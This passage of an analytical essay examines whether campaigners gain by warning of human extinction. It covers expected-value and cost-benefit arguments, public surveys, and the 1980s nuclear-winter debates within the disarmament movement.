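| Risk of extinction per century | Expected future people | Multiple of a war that kills 500 million |
|---|---|---|
| None for ten million years | 500 trillion | 1,000,000 |
| 0.1% | 5 trillion | 10,000 |
| 1% | 495 billion | 990 |
| 20% | 20 billion | 40 |

Many of those most worried about extinction put the risk this century at 15 to 20 percent. If they expect the risk to stay that high in later centuries, most of Sagan's factor of a million disappears. Their estimate then weakens the argument from the size of the future, because preventing extinction now saves fewer future lives if humanity will probably die out soon anyway.

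The usual reply is that we live in a "time of perils", a dangerous period after which the risk will fall to a permanently low level. Even a small chance of this changes the result. If humanity, having survived this century, has a 1 percent chance of becoming safe for ten million years, that alone adds 5 trillion expected people, far more than the 20 billion in the last row. Some estimates of the future are also much larger than Sagan's. *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks*, a reply posted on a forum, mentions one of 10⁵² people, which is so large that dividing it by a million makes no practical difference.

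Population decline is a separate difficulty. Thorstad cites a projection by Mike Geruso and Dean Spears in which birth rates settle at 1.66 children per woman. Only 20 to 30 billion more people would ever be born, even with no risk of extinction. That is about three times the number of people alive today. Wars and famines would also matter more by comparison, because their effect on the number of future births can be within one or two orders of magnitude of extinction's. Nobody can predict birth rates for the next thousand years, and Thorstad admits that these projections could be wrong, but Sagan was also guessing when he assumed a constant population over a far longer period.

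### May a tiny probability be multiplied by a vast loss?

The sum can guide policy only when someone multiplies it by a probability. On Sagan's figures, reducing the chance of extinction by one in a million is worth 500 million lives. Bostrom reached a similar result in 2013. He estimated that there could be 10¹⁶ future people and concluded that removing a millionth of a percentage point of risk would be worth at least a hundred million lives.

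Expected value is the sum of each outcome's value times its probability. It works well for insurance. But if a possible gain is large enough, it requires people to give up almost anything for a change in its probability too small to measure, which critics call fanaticism. People can avoid this by ignoring very small probabilities or by giving extra weight to guaranteed gains. Both approaches have drawbacks. For example, any cut-off for small probabilities is arbitrary, and many ignored risks can add up to a large one.

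Sagan never relied on tiny probabilities. He thought it wise to contemplate the worst "especially when its probability is not extremely small", and he opened his article by saying that apocalyptic predictions need higher standards of evidence than other claims. That requirement is in tension with his own expected-value calculation, since under expected value larger stakes justify acting on weaker evidence.

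### Counting only people now alive

A campaigner can drop all three assumptions and simply count deaths among the living. The tournament forecasts in the previous section provide the probabilities, and subtracting extinction from catastrophe leaves the chance of a lesser catastrophe, one with survivors. Extinction costs 8 billion lives, and a lesser catastrophe costs at least 800 million, the tournament's threshold. For the AI experts, this gives

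extinction: 3% × 8 billion = 240 million expected deaths

lesser catastrophe: (12% − 3%) × 800 million = 72 million expected deaths

| Forecasts to 2100 | Expected deaths, extinction | Expected deaths, lesser catastrophe | Extinction's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI, experts | 240 million | 72 million | 77% |
| AI, superforecasters | 30 million | 14 million | 68% |
| Nuclear, experts | 44 million | 60 million | 42% |
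| Nuclear, superforecasters | 6 million | 31 million | 16% |

Extinction kills ten times as many people as the smallest event that counts as a catastrophe, so it accounts for most of the expected deaths whenever more than one catastrophe in eleven would end in extinction. Both groups' AI forecasts are above that threshold, and both nuclear forecasts are below it. An AI campaigner who leaves out extinction therefore omits most of the expected deaths, even if unborn people count for nothing, while a nuclear campaigner who does so still includes most of them. But the lesser AI catastrophes still account for 14 to 72 million expected deaths, which is more than enough to justify action.

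Counting only 800 million deaths for each lesser catastrophe overstates extinction's share of expected deaths. A lesser catastrophe could kill 6 billion people, and nobody asked the forecasters for an average. On the experts' figures, lesser AI catastrophes would account for as many expected deaths as extinction if they killed 2.7 billion people on average. On the superforecasters' figures, that average would be 1.7 billion. For nuclear war, the higher of the two estimates of famine deaths exceeds 5 billion. At 5 billion deaths per lesser catastrophe, the superforecasters' expected deaths from lesser nuclear catastrophes rise from 31 million to 196 million. The table also leaves out every disaster that kills less than a tenth of humanity.

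Timing changes the result too. On the AI experts' forecasts for 2030, lesser catastrophes account for more expected deaths than extinction does, even with the floor (2.6 million against 1.6 million). Few people alive today will live to the 2090s, so if extinction is likelier late in the century than early, the table overstates extinction's share of expected deaths for anyone who counts only people alive now.

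### The cost-benefit case

Governments already put a price on reducing the risk of death when they decide on road safety or pollution. Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes*, apply the same method to disasters that would kill at least 5 billion people. They argue that the United States should spend far more on preventing them even if future generations do not matter.

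In "How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?", Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley start from estimates that the risk of catastrophe over the next century is 10 percent from AI, 3 percent from engineered pandemics and 5 percent from nuclear war. Together these imply a risk of about 1.85 percent per decade. They also imply a 1 percent chance that a given American will die in such a disaster within ten years, about ten times the chance of dying in a car accident. Shulman and Thornley list measures such as better protective equipment, monitoring wastewater for new pathogens, AI safety research and taking missiles off high alert. They expect these measures to cost less than $400 billion in total over the decade and to reduce the risk of catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points.

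The benefit follows in four steps:

- A catastrophe would kill at least five-ninths of the population, so each American's risk of death falls by about 0.055 percentage points.
- Across 330 million people, that saves 181,500 lives on average.
- At $7 million per life, the lowest figure the US Department of Transportation uses, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
- If the benefit arrives only after ten years and the government discounts it at 7 percent a year, it is worth $646 billion today.

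The package passes a cost-benefit test, and about $517 billion of the benefit goes to Americans who are already alive. Under assumptions that Shulman and Thornley find more reasonable, including a 0.5 percentage point reduction in risk, the benefits are more than twenty times the costs.

The case for the spending depends on how much risk it removes, which they judged rather than measured. The package breaks even if it reduces risk by about 0.06 percentage points, a modest share (one thirtieth) of the risk they assume. But if the true risk were a tenth of their figure, the package would have to remove a third of it to break even. Their preferred estimate, a reduction of 0.5 points, is already more than a quarter of the risk they assume for the decade.

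The argument also leans on extinction more than it first appears to. The figures for AI and pandemics come from the philosopher Toby Ord, who was estimating the chance of existential catastrophe. Shulman and Thornley don't need extinction to be uniquely bad, but more than half of their total risk is an estimate of how likely AI is to destroy humanity's future. A sceptic who rejects such estimates for AI will reject much of this calculation as well. (An existential catastrophe also need not kill 5 billion people.)

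Shulman and Thornley's case for pandemic measures is much harder to dispute. One estimate puts the cost of COVID-19 to the United States at $16 trillion, so reducing the yearly chance of a similar pandemic by 0.2 percentage points is worth $32 billion a year. They expect their measures to cost less than that. Pandemics of this size have occurred about once a century, so the argument doesn't depend on forecasting an unprecedented event. That is a yearly chance of 1 percent, so the measures would have to prevent one in five such pandemics to achieve the reduction.

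### Policies that still need extinction

Some policies make little sense unless extinction is far worse than mass death. The clearest example is building refuges where a few people could survive a catastrophe and rebuild afterwards. Refuges would save almost nobody now alive, but they could prevent extinction, which is the difference between Parfit's two wars. Shulman and Thornley suggest that governments fund refuges to the extent that citizens care about them. If Americans were willing to pay an average of $5 a year, the total would be $1.65 billion a year.

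The same applies to the ways of reducing risks from AI and pathogens that require the largest sacrifices, such as paying researchers large salaries to leave dangerous fields, or regulating so cautiously that people go without cures and cheaper goods. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) weighs the benefits of science to people alive now and their near descendants against the deaths that new technology might cause. It finds that science would stop being worthwhile if it added about 0.12 percentage points to mortality. The tournament's forecasts imply an increase of only 0.002 to 0.04 points. A campaigner who wants to slow science as a whole would therefore need higher estimates of the danger or a much greater concern for the distant future. The calculation does not settle whether to slow one unusually dangerous line of research.

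Ord puts the chance of a full-scale nuclear war over the next hundred years at 5 percent, but the chance of an existential catastrophe from nuclear war at only 0.1 percent. If funders with a fixed budget treated extinction as overwhelmingly important, they would probably move money from nuclear risk towards AI and pathogens. This gives nuclear campaigners a practical reason to emphasise mass casualties rather than extinction.

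Shulman and Thornley think that a government which treated the loss of future generations as overwhelming would soon lose voters' support, because it would have to tax the living heavily for tiny reductions in risk. They also think it would gain little, since the cheapest and most effective measures pass an ordinary cost-benefit test anyway. That second claim is weaker for AI. If safety research failed and only a long halt to development would work, the halt would cost far more than the research, and people would again have to argue about how much weight to give extinction.

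Extreme demands can also arise without much concern for distant generations. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) models an imaginary planner who, in the baseline case, discounts the future at 3 percent a year, so that a benefit a century away counts for about a twentieth of its value. Even if the risk were only about 1 percent, the figure the model uses for the view of the sceptical computer scientist Yann LeCun, the planner would give up at least 10 percent of consumption every year to avoid it. Much of this willingness probably comes from the model's assumptions about risk aversion, but a 1 percent chance of everyone dying is still a very large risk by ordinary standards.

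### What other people judge

Schubert and colleagues tested Parfit's prediction on the public. They asked people to rank three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that immediately kills 80 percent of the world's population, and one that kills everyone. They used 80 percent instead of Parfit's 99 to make recovery more plausible. People who ranked the outcomes in that order, from best to worst, then said whether the difference was greater between the first and second or between the second and third. The researchers counted those who chose the latter as finding extinction uniquely bad.

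Other participants saw altered versions, one with zebras instead of people and another with sterility instead of death. In a third, the researchers asked participants to remember the long-term consequences and explained that humanity could recover from the lesser catastrophe. In a fourth, survivors would eventually enjoy a very long future without war, crime or sadness. The researchers ran the study with 1,251 people in Britain and 855 in the United States, and gave two of the versions to 196 Oxford students and to 71 people who considered existential risk the most important cause. The table shows the percentage who found extinction uniquely bad.

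| Version | Britain | United States | Oxford students | Existential-risk supporters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 23 | 19 | 37 | 86 |
| Zebras | 44 | 35 | – | – |
| Sterility | 47 | 29 | – | – |
| Long-term reminder | 50 | 39 | – | – |
| Very good future | 77 | 67 | 77 | 95 |

Parfit was right about most people. Without prompting, about four in five members of the public do not find extinction uniquely bad, but the people most likely to work against it do. This gap, shown in the first row, helps explain why some campaigners misjudge their audience.

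Schubert and colleagues think that people focus on the victims and neglect the future. The zebra and sterility versions support this, since both make the immediate suffering less vivid, though the sterility effect in the American sample could be due to chance. The reminder is harder to interpret because it both drew attention to the future and told people that humanity could recover from losing 80 percent of its population. The plain version didn't mention recovery, and anyone who assumed it was impossible had good reason to see little difference between the two disasters. The last version produced majorities, but only by describing as certain a world that no campaigner can promise.

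People can think extinction is worse than other catastrophes without giving it priority. In *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (2026), Coleman, Caviola and colleagues describe five studies in the United States and China. They asked whether extinction would be bad at all, how likely it is and how much it should matter to governments, but not whether it is uniquely bad compared with a catastrophe that leaves survivors.

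Between 66 and 70 percent of participants in three of the surveys said that extinction within the next century would be bad. The median American put its probability at 5 percent, but said it would need to reach 30 percent for preventing extinction to become society's highest priority. For the median Chinese participant, the figures were 15 and 40 percent. When 251 Americans ranked eight issues, preventing extinction came sixth on average, behind health care, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order, and ahead of transport and car crashes.

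The answers depend heavily on how the question is asked. In another of the surveys, 63 percent of Americans agreed that reducing the risk of extinction should be the very highest priority, when they had nothing to compare it with. The median participant in that survey also wanted to spend 11 percent of global income on it. A campaign that quotes such figures should expect support to shrink once people have to choose between spending money on this and spending it on a hospital.

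Coleman and colleagues also tried to change people's priorities with two versions of the argument from large stakes. In an experiment with 1,000 Americans, half first said how likely the death of everyone in a city of one million would have to be for preventing it to become the top priority. This lowered the median probability at which they would make extinction the top priority from 20 percent to 9.5 percent. But when they divided resources between extinction and other issues, they did not give extinction significantly more than the control group did. In the other experiment, some of the 568 participants spent 10 to 15 minutes learning to multiply probabilities by consequences. Most passed the practice questions, but their priorities did not change either, and their median estimate of the chance of extinction fell from 12 to 5 percent.

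Shulman and Thornley cite the earlier study as a reason to hope that arguments about the future could win public support. The newer experiments make that less likely, at least for short arguments. People can accept that the stakes are larger and still want the money to go to health care. A campaigner who relies on Sagan's calculation may persuade an audience that extinction would be worse than they had thought without persuading them to do more to prevent it.

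## What did claiming extinction do for the nuclear disarmament movement in the 1980s?

Peace activists were arguing about whether to talk of extinction long before psychologists ran experiments on the question. Brian Martin, a physicist and peace campaigner in Australia, made the fullest early case against it from inside the movement. In *Critique of nuclear extinction*, Martin (1982) said that the belief that nuclear war would cause human extinction had little or no scientific basis and made the movement less effective. He expected some readers to call him an apologist for the military. He answered that activists who exaggerate the danger should have to show that exaggeration helps, and that nobody had shown this.

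### Martin's case

Martin estimated that a war in which the great powers exploded most of their nuclear weapons would directly kill 400 to 450 million people, mainly in the United States, Europe and the Soviet Union. Starvation and epidemics might kill several hundred million more, though he thought that figure very uncertain. Some 4 billion people, about nine-tenths of humanity at the time, would survive, most of them physically unharmed.

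He had looked for scientific arguments that nuclear war could kill everyone and found only two of any substance. One predicted fatal genetic defects from strontium-90, a radioactive product of nuclear explosions, and almost no other scientists accepted it. The other required at least ten times the existing stockpiles. Popular belief leaned more on "overkill", the idea that the arsenals could kill everyone on Earth several times over. Martin thought that people arrived at such figures by extrapolating from Hiroshima, where a bomb with the force of 13,000 tonnes of high explosive killed perhaps 130,000 people:

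130,000 deaths ÷ 13,000 tonnes = 10 deaths per tonne

10 deaths per tonne × 6.5 billion tonnes in a full-scale war = 65 billion deaths

That is more than 12 times the population of the world in 1982. Martin compared this logic of overkill to saying that the oceans hold enough water to drown everyone 12 times. A bomb a thousand times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima would not have killed a thousand times as many people there, because only about 250,000 lived in the city. At that larger bomb's rate of deaths per tonne, the same war would kill fewer than one person in 25. This is too low as a forecast, since an attacker would use many smaller bombs on many cities.

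Martin listed twelve possible reasons why people exaggerate, and several apply mainly to activists. People whose warnings are ignored are tempted to exaggerate the danger. Activists who distrusted the armed forces assumed that military estimates of casualties must be too low. They also tended to take a moderate estimate as a sign of lukewarm opposition, although a person can think that a war would kill 100 million people and still oppose it completely. Western activists may have mistaken the destruction of their own societies for the end of humanity. A global nuclear war would mostly kill people in rich countries, and Martin pointed out that hunger might well have killed more people, nearly all of them poor, over the previous 50 or 100 years.

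People who did nothing had a different reason to believe the worst. If nuclear war would kill everyone and nobody could prevent it, there was no point in joining a campaign or even thinking about the subject. Martin therefore suggested that the movement describe the danger in milder terms and spend more time on what people could do in their daily lives.

His most original charge was that the movement had no plan for a nuclear war that left most people alive. He described three such wars. In the smallest, a war in the Middle East kills a few hundred thousand people, the superpowers put their forces on the highest alert, and governments declare states of emergency and round up dissidents. In the next, the superpowers exchange a limited number of weapons and 5 or 10 million people die. In the largest, 200 million die, but governments survive and rule brutally to rebuild. Activists who think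 that any nuclear war is the end of the world have no reason to prepare for such governments. They had even worked hard to argue that a limited nuclear war was impossible, because admitting it was possible seemed to make it more acceptable.

This charge holds up well because it applies to any nuclear war that leaves organised states behind, whatever the exact death toll. Martin's psychological argument is weaker because he did not measure any of his twelve motives. He thought exaggeration could serve both active and inactive people, so we can't tell from his list which effect was larger. He cited experiments on subjects such as smoking to support the idea that milder warnings work better.

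That research was already beginning to contradict him. *Scared stiff* (1986), an article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, describes a 1953 study in which a frightening lecture on dental disease was less effective than a mild one at getting ninth graders to brush their teeth. Later work gave this finding little support, and two reviews found that the more frightening a message was, the more people changed their behaviour. The article still advised activists against using fear, because nearly all of these studies began with people who cared little about the danger. Most Americans, it argued, already knew that nuclear war would be dreadful and protected themselves by refusing to feel anything about it, a state that the psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton called psychic numbing. Hardly anyone had tested frightening messages on people in that state, for ethical reasons, so the advice was an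 informed guess, which the article called a "wager".

### The discovery of nuclear winter

Martin's paper appeared just before the research that gave the extinction claim its best scientific support. In 1971 a spacecraft reached Mars during a global dust storm, and Carl Sagan and his colleagues measured how the dust warmed the air and cooled the darkened surface. They later applied the same physics to volcanic eruptions on Earth and then to nuclear war. Meanwhile, the chemists Paul Crutzen and John Birks had pointed out that burning cities and forests would produce huge amounts of smoke.

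*Nuclear Winter* (Sagan, 1983) reported his team's computer models of several dozen possible wars. The main case was a 5,000-megaton war (one megaton equals a million tons of TNT), with a fifth of the explosive power used on cities and industry. In that case, sunlight at ground level fell to a few percent of normal. The table compares these findings with what Martin had expected a year earlier.

| Effect of a large nuclear war | Martin | Sagan |
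|---|---|---|
| Direct deaths | 400 to 450 million | 1.1 billion, plus 1.1 billion seriously injured (a World Health Organization estimate) |
| Climate | Slow changes over years or decades | Land at −25°C, except for narrow strips of coast, and below freezing for months |
| Southern Hemisphere | Mostly unscathed | Darkness and cold, less severe than in the north |
| Survivors | About 4 billion | Prehistoric population levels or fewer, with a "real possibility" of none |

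The most surprising result was that a war of only 100 megatons, less than 1 percent of the world's arsenals, produced almost as much cold and darkness as a much larger war if all the bombs exploded over cities. *Nuclear Winter*, a critical 1985 article in the libertarian magazine *Reason*, explained that smoke from cities caused most of the cooling in the model, and that the small war involved about half as many explosions over cities as the large one (1,000 against roughly 2,000). Sagan's team had also assumed that the cities in the small war contained twice as much flammable material, and the article found no justification for this.

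Sagan published his account in Parade, a Sunday newspaper supplement, on 30 October 1983. Smithsonian magazine's *When Carl Sagan Warned the World About Nuclear Winter* reports that more than 10 million Americans received the issue, which had the question of whether nuclear war would be the end of the world on its cover. The journal Science published the team's paper nearly eight weeks later, on 23 December. Sagan said that more than 100 scientists had already examined the results, but other scientists could not read the published study until after most Parade readers had heard its conclusion. Reason reports that a public relations firm had been working on the launch since April, at a cost that eventually reached $100,000. Sagan believed that officials in Ronald Reagan's administration thought a nuclear war winnable, or at least survivable, and that a scientific paper alone would not change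 their minds.

In a companion paper in Science, biologists led by Paul Ehrlich assessed what the cold and darkness would do to living things and wrote that they could not exclude the extinction of *Homo sapiens*. (Smithsonian magazine attributes this sentence to Sagan's team.) According to Time, Ehrlich told a conference in Washington just after the Parade article that at best small bands of hunters and gatherers would survive in the Southern Hemisphere. The paper's wording is weaker than Sagan's "real possibility", because a scientist who cannot exclude an outcome may still think it very unlikely. Most people who read Parade never saw the more cautious wording.

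Disarmament campaigners welcomed the findings. Randall Kehler, who coordinated the Nuclear Weapons Freeze Campaign, said the study could not "be written off as the rhetoric of antinuke activists". His campaign wanted the United States and the Soviet Union to stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. But the findings did not fit that demand very well. A freeze would have left the two countries with about 17,000 strategic warheads between them, and Sagan put the number the world could conceivably survive at fewer than 1,000. According to Time, the main political lesson Sagan drew was that arms-control talks should aim for very deep cuts rather than a freeze or total disarmament.

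If the 1983 models were right, Martin had seriously misjudged how quickly the climate would change. He had expected it to change slowly enough for most people to survive, and famine to strike mainly the bombed countries. But he had considered smoke. He cited Crutzen and Birks, allowed for months of reduced sunlight and widespread starvation, and wrote that scientists would probably discover further major hazards. His point about preparing for smaller wars also still held, except for wars in which many cities burned.

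### Martin and Pittock

Martin returned to the subject in May 1984 in the newsletter of Scientists Against Nuclear Arms, of which he was a member, and now treated nuclear winter as the latest in a series of doomsday beliefs. In the 1930s some campaigners had predicted that air raids would obliterate civilisation, but the Second World War showed that the military forecasts behind their prediction had greatly exaggerated the deaths per tonne of bombs. In the 1950s people feared that fallout would slowly envelop the Earth, as it does in Nevil Shute's novel *On the Beach*. Jonathan Schell had based his picture of human extinction almost entirely on damage to the ozone layer, but the superpowers were replacing their largest warheads with smaller ones that would damage it much less.

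Martin accepted that nuclear winter might kill several hundred million more people than the explosions would, but he doubted it would do much harm near the equator, in India for example. He complained that researchers concentrated on the worst cases, and that nobody seemed to have asked whether people could move to the milder coasts or eat grain themselves instead of feeding it to cattle.

Martin also objected on political grounds. He argued that if everyone could die at any moment, only the leaders of the superpowers could act fast enough, so activists would end up appealing to them. Sagan had advised Parade readers to write to the American and Soviet presidents. Martin believed that war grew out of institutions such as the state, and he thought decades of failed negotiations showed how little such appeals achieved.

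In September, the Australian atmospheric scientist Barrie Pittock replied in *Comment on Brian Martin's "Extinction politics"* (Pittock, 1984). He argued that smoke would probably reach the tropics within weeks and keep temperatures there below freezing for months. The contrast between cold land and warmer sea would cause violent storms along the coasts where Martin wanted people to take refuge, and nobody had enough grain in reserve to feed a couple of billion people for a year or two. Pittock added that Martin had been unfair to Schell, who had said explicitly that extinction was not certain and had argued that the mere possibility mattered.

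Pittock agreed that most people felt helpless, but he did not think milder warnings would change this. In his experience, people needed to feel personally threatened or outraged, and they also needed hope, which the peace movement had to provide. His view was quite close to Martin's, since both men thought activists should offer people something to do, but they disagreed about whether fear of extinction helped or got in the way.

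Pittock's other political argument was that the possibility of extinction left defenders of nuclear weapons with only one justification, deterrence. They could not recommend the weapons as a way to win a war if using them might kill everyone. They could only argue that the threat of terrible retaliation would keep enemies from attacking. But deterrence can fail, and Pittock thought that no rational person could accept that risk if failure could mean extinction.

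Martin did not think rationality led to any particular policy. He pointed to an Australian government paper from the same year, which accepted that nuclear war might destroy the world and concluded that Australia should keep mining uranium and hosting American military bases. The government had also used nuclear winter as an argument for the bases. Martin warned that a movement that relied on extinction would be in trouble if scientists later found they had overestimated the danger. He thought it safer to say that nuclear war would kill many millions of people, because nobody could refute that.

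The scientific part of this exchange mattered less than its length suggests. Pittock needed extinction only to be possible, and Martin needed it only to be uncertain, so both could have been right. The dispute about deterrence is easier to judge, because the other side soon gave its answer. Reason granted for the sake of argument that nuclear winter might be real and found several new reasons to keep arming:

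- Since burning cities make the most smoke, planners should aim at military sites, which calls for new weapons.
- Neutron bombs, which kill mainly by radiation, would start fewer fires than ordinary warheads.
- Missile defences in space, which Reagan had proposed as the Strategic Defense Initiative, would reduce the number of explosions even if they were not fully effective.
- A freeze would be the worst response, because it would preserve the older Soviet weapons that posed the greatest risk to the climate.

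Pittock had therefore underestimated his opponents, who could accept much of the science and propose cleaner ways to fight instead of relying on deterrence alone. However, such arguments work much better against an effect that depends on how countries fight than against a claim that any nuclear war means extinction. Reason could make these arguments because Sagan's team had explained how nuclear winter would come about, and military planners could learn from that explanation what to avoid.

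### The scientific retreat

Scientists did revise the danger downwards, within two years of Martin's warning. In 1986 the climate modellers Starley Thompson and Stephen Schneider published a reassessment in Foreign Affairs, where Sagan had earlier set out the policy implications of nuclear winter. The 1983 model had treated the atmosphere as a single column of air, ignored the heat stored in the oceans, and assumed that a uniform cloud would immediately cover the whole Northern Hemisphere. Thompson and Schneider's three-dimensional model produced much milder cooling, closer to autumn than to winter. They concluded that global apocalyptic outcomes were extremely improbable, but still thought that damage to agriculture could endanger people far from the fighting.

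Critics had been saying similar things before the reassessment. Reason argued in 1985 that gaps in the cloud would let in more sunlight, that rain would wash out much of the smoke, and that the oceans would warm the air. It also quoted weapons specialists who thought the team had overestimated the smoke by a factor of ten. Better models confirmed that the gaps and oceans mattered. But Reason also charged that Sagan was a "prophet of doom" with a political agenda, in a tradition going back to *Silent Spring*, Rachel Carson's 1962 book about pesticides. After the reassessment, the physicist Russell Seitz announced in the conservative journal The National Interest that nuclear winter had melted down, and he accused its proponents of letting politics corrupt their science.

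Sagan's fame made nuclear winter easier to discredit, because the public came to associate the theory with him alone and attacks on him also damaged it. According to Smithsonian magazine, he had done little of the research himself, but his colleagues needed a well-known figure to protect them, partly because NASA employed several of them and its managers feared retaliation from the White House. In 1984 a small group of physicists and astronomers who supported missile defence founded the George C. Marshall Institute, which pressed news organisations to balance critical reports on the Strategic Defense Initiative with favourable ones. The institute later used the same methods against climate science.

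The forecast that hurt Sagan most came in January 1991, five years after the reassessment. As war in the Persian Gulf began, he warned that smoke from burning Kuwaiti oil wells could rise high enough to disrupt agriculture across much of South Asia. Iraqi forces set fire to hundreds of wells. The smoke blackened the sky over the Gulf and cooled the region, but most of it stayed too low to spread around the world, and the harvests did not fail. Sagan later listed the forecast among his mistakes in *The Demon-Haunted World*. In a 2003 lecture, the novelist Michael Crichton cited both the forecast and nuclear winter as examples of scientists letting politics replace proof.

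The fires in Kuwait were a poor test of nuclear winter, since oil wells in a desert burn differently from cities. But both predictions required smoke to rise high into the atmosphere and stay there, and Sagan's forecast for Kuwait was the first that the public could check. It predicted failed crops in one part of the world, not extinction. His experience in 1991 shows that a smaller claim can still go wrong if it depends on the same disputed mechanism as the larger one. Martin had assumed that campaigners would be safe if they kept to smaller claims, which was true of his own example, that nuclear war would kill many millions.

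### Disputes inside the movement

Local peace groups disagreed about how to talk about the bomb. In his fieldwork among American disarmament activists, Benford counted 51 disputes over framing, many of them about blame. Benford and Snow report that groups quarrelled bitterly over whether the nuclear threat came mainly from a decline in morality, runaway technology, the arms industry, capitalism, an outdated system of states, or one or both of the superpowers. *The Role of Ideas* reports that in Austin, Texas, some groups wanted to attack the underlying causes of the arms race, while others wanted to concentrate on particular policies and politicians.

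A shared belief that everyone might die did not settle any of this or help the groups choose a target or a demand. It may have helped keep them together despite their differences, since a socialist and a Quaker could both accept it without agreeing on anything else.

As some activists stressed how grave and urgent the threat was, their confidence fell. They overcame this by appealing to duty, which can keep people going even when they doubt they will succeed. Their loss of confidence supports part of Martin's argument, and it is better evidence than his own because Benford watched activists at work. But it doesn't show that talk of extinction is worse than talk of mass death, because a warning that 450 million people could die next year is also grave and urgent.

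The speech that worried the movement most was about mass casualties rather than extinction. Helen Caldicott, an Australian paediatrician who revived the American group Physicians for Social Responsibility, toured the United States describing what a small nuclear warhead would do if it exploded where her listeners were sitting. Activists called this speech the "bombing run", and hundreds of them gave versions of it. *Scared stiff* credits Caldicott with bringing thousands of people into the movement. But by 1984 the group's director, Jane Wales, thought the time for such speeches had passed. She realised this when someone interrupted one to say, "We know all that, but what can we do?"

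*Scared stiff* describes a 1983 study in which antinuclear activists thought nuclear war more likely than other people did and worried about it more, but were also more likely to think that citizens could prevent it. People who already felt capable may have been more likely to join, so the study doesn't show that campaigning gave activists this confidence. It does suggest that the movement was bound to have trouble recruiting frightened people who lacked it.

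Nuclear campaigners still face this problem. In *How Research Findings Drive Storytelling Imperatives* (2025), the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American organisation, says that the public does not believe it can influence nuclear policy. It advises campaigners to combine urgency with hope and to tell stories of people who brought about change. It still recommends talking about nuclear winter, but warns against evoking fear of other countries, which can make people want more nuclear weapons.

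Some critics on the left had a deeper objection to doomsday talk. In *Doomsday or Deterrence?*, Ferenc Feher and Agnes Heller argued that the peace movement valued life too much and freedom too little. If the alternative is everyone's death, almost any surrender can look reasonable, including surrender to the Soviet Union. Martin reviewed the book and agreed that a drive to protect life at any price could endanger other values. But he found no evidence that more than a small minority of the movement accepted the slogan "better Red than dead", which Feher and Heller treated as its creed. Still, they identified a real disadvantage of warning of extinction, which is that it invites the accusation that a campaign would give up anything to survive. A campaign that warns of mass casualties is less exposed to this accusation because it can weigh lives against freedom, as people do in any war.

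### How much can the claim take credit for?

The movement was at its largest before the public had heard of nuclear winter. In June 1982 demonstrators filled New York's Central Park for what was then the biggest protest in American history, timed to coincide with a United Nations session on disarmament. The Parade article on nuclear winter appeared sixteen months later.

Schell's book came out in 1982 to great acclaim, and it probably brought some people to the park. But by Martin's account, a belief that nuclear war would kill most or all of humanity had been widespread since the 1950s. The belief was therefore common both in years of mass protest and in years with hardly any, so it cannot explain why people protested in 1982. *Scared stiff* mentions more recent changes: the Reagan administration's talk of fighting a nuclear war, a new generation of weapons, and the decline of détente (the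 earlier easing of relations with the Soviet Union).

Research on protest suggests the same. The sociologist David Meyer argues that antinuclear movements peak in response to changes in politics, technology and strategy, and that the attention an issue gets need not match its urgency. His evidence includes the Doomsday Clock, which shows how close scientists think the world is to catastrophe. The clock moved from 17 minutes to midnight in 1991 to 90 seconds by 2023, yet there was no movement on the scale of the Freeze. A statistical study by the political scientist Michael Heaney is consistent with the idea that protests respond to the Republican Party's positions and that the Democratic Party then responds to the protests. *Introduction* (2025), which opens a collection on the disarmament movement's strategy, notes that dangers people recognise usually don't produce a mass movement.

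The Freeze also had an unusually simple demand. In California, organisers drafted a ballot measure that called for a freeze and for moving money from nuclear weapons to human needs. Polls showed that it would lose, so they rewrote it to cover only the weapons, without changing how they described the danger, and it passed. *Scared stiff* credits the Freeze's millions of new supporters in 1982 to "credible hope", and says that by 1985 many of them had lost faith in a freeze and some had stopped taking part. Nuclear winter was getting the most attention in those years. That attention may have kept others from leaving, but it did not prevent the decline.

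Sagan had more success with people in power. He debated nuclear winter before Congress in 1984, and Pope John Paul II invited him to discuss it. When the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev met Reagan in 1988, he mentioned Sagan as a major influence on ending the spread of nuclear weapons, according to Smithsonian magazine. This is the best evidence that the warning affected arms control, but Gorbachev made the remark in the course of diplomacy, after the two leaders had signed their treaty on intermediate-range missiles in December 1987. He also had other reasons to want cuts, including the cost of the arms race to a failing economy. And he could have learned about nuclear winter from Soviet scientists, who told the 1983 conference that they had independently reached roughly the same conclusions.

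Nobody at the time tested whether warnings of extinction moved people more than warnings of mass death. Research on what the public thinks about nuclear weapons is still thin. Kause and colleagues (2026) mapped the field and found renewed interest but not yet a coherent research community. Nuclear winter could have changed a leader's mind even without the threat of extinction. The astrobiologist David Grinspoon, whose family was close to Sagan, told Smithsonian magazine that the lesson of nuclear winter is that nuclear weapons differ from other weapons, because a country cannot use them on an enemy without harming itself. An American or Soviet general who believed that a successful first strike would starve his own country had reason enough to give up the plan, even if people survived elsewhere.

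## What changed when nuclear campaigners turned to humanitarian consequences?

When the Cold War ended, most of the public stopped thinking about nuclear weapons and diplomacy slowed. In 2005 a conference to review the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), the main agreement on nuclear weapons, failed. That year Ron McCoy, a Malaysian obstetrician and a former co-president of International Physicians for the Prevention of Nuclear War (IPPNW), a federation of doctors' groups, proposed a new campaign modelled on the one that had won a ban on landmines. His colleagues in Melbourne launched the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons (ICAN) in April 2007.

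In *ICAN's Origins*, Hawkins, Sweeney and Ruff (2019) write that they and the other founders agreed to base the campaign's case on the catastrophic consequences of any use of nuclear weapons, the "existential danger" of nuclear war, and the impossibility of responding effectively to even one nuclear explosion in a city. From about 2010, ICAN, the Red Cross and sympathetic governments led with the last of these arguments. It is a much smaller claim than those the two sides debated in the 1980s, because it depends on the effects of only one bomb.

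### Why one bomb was enough

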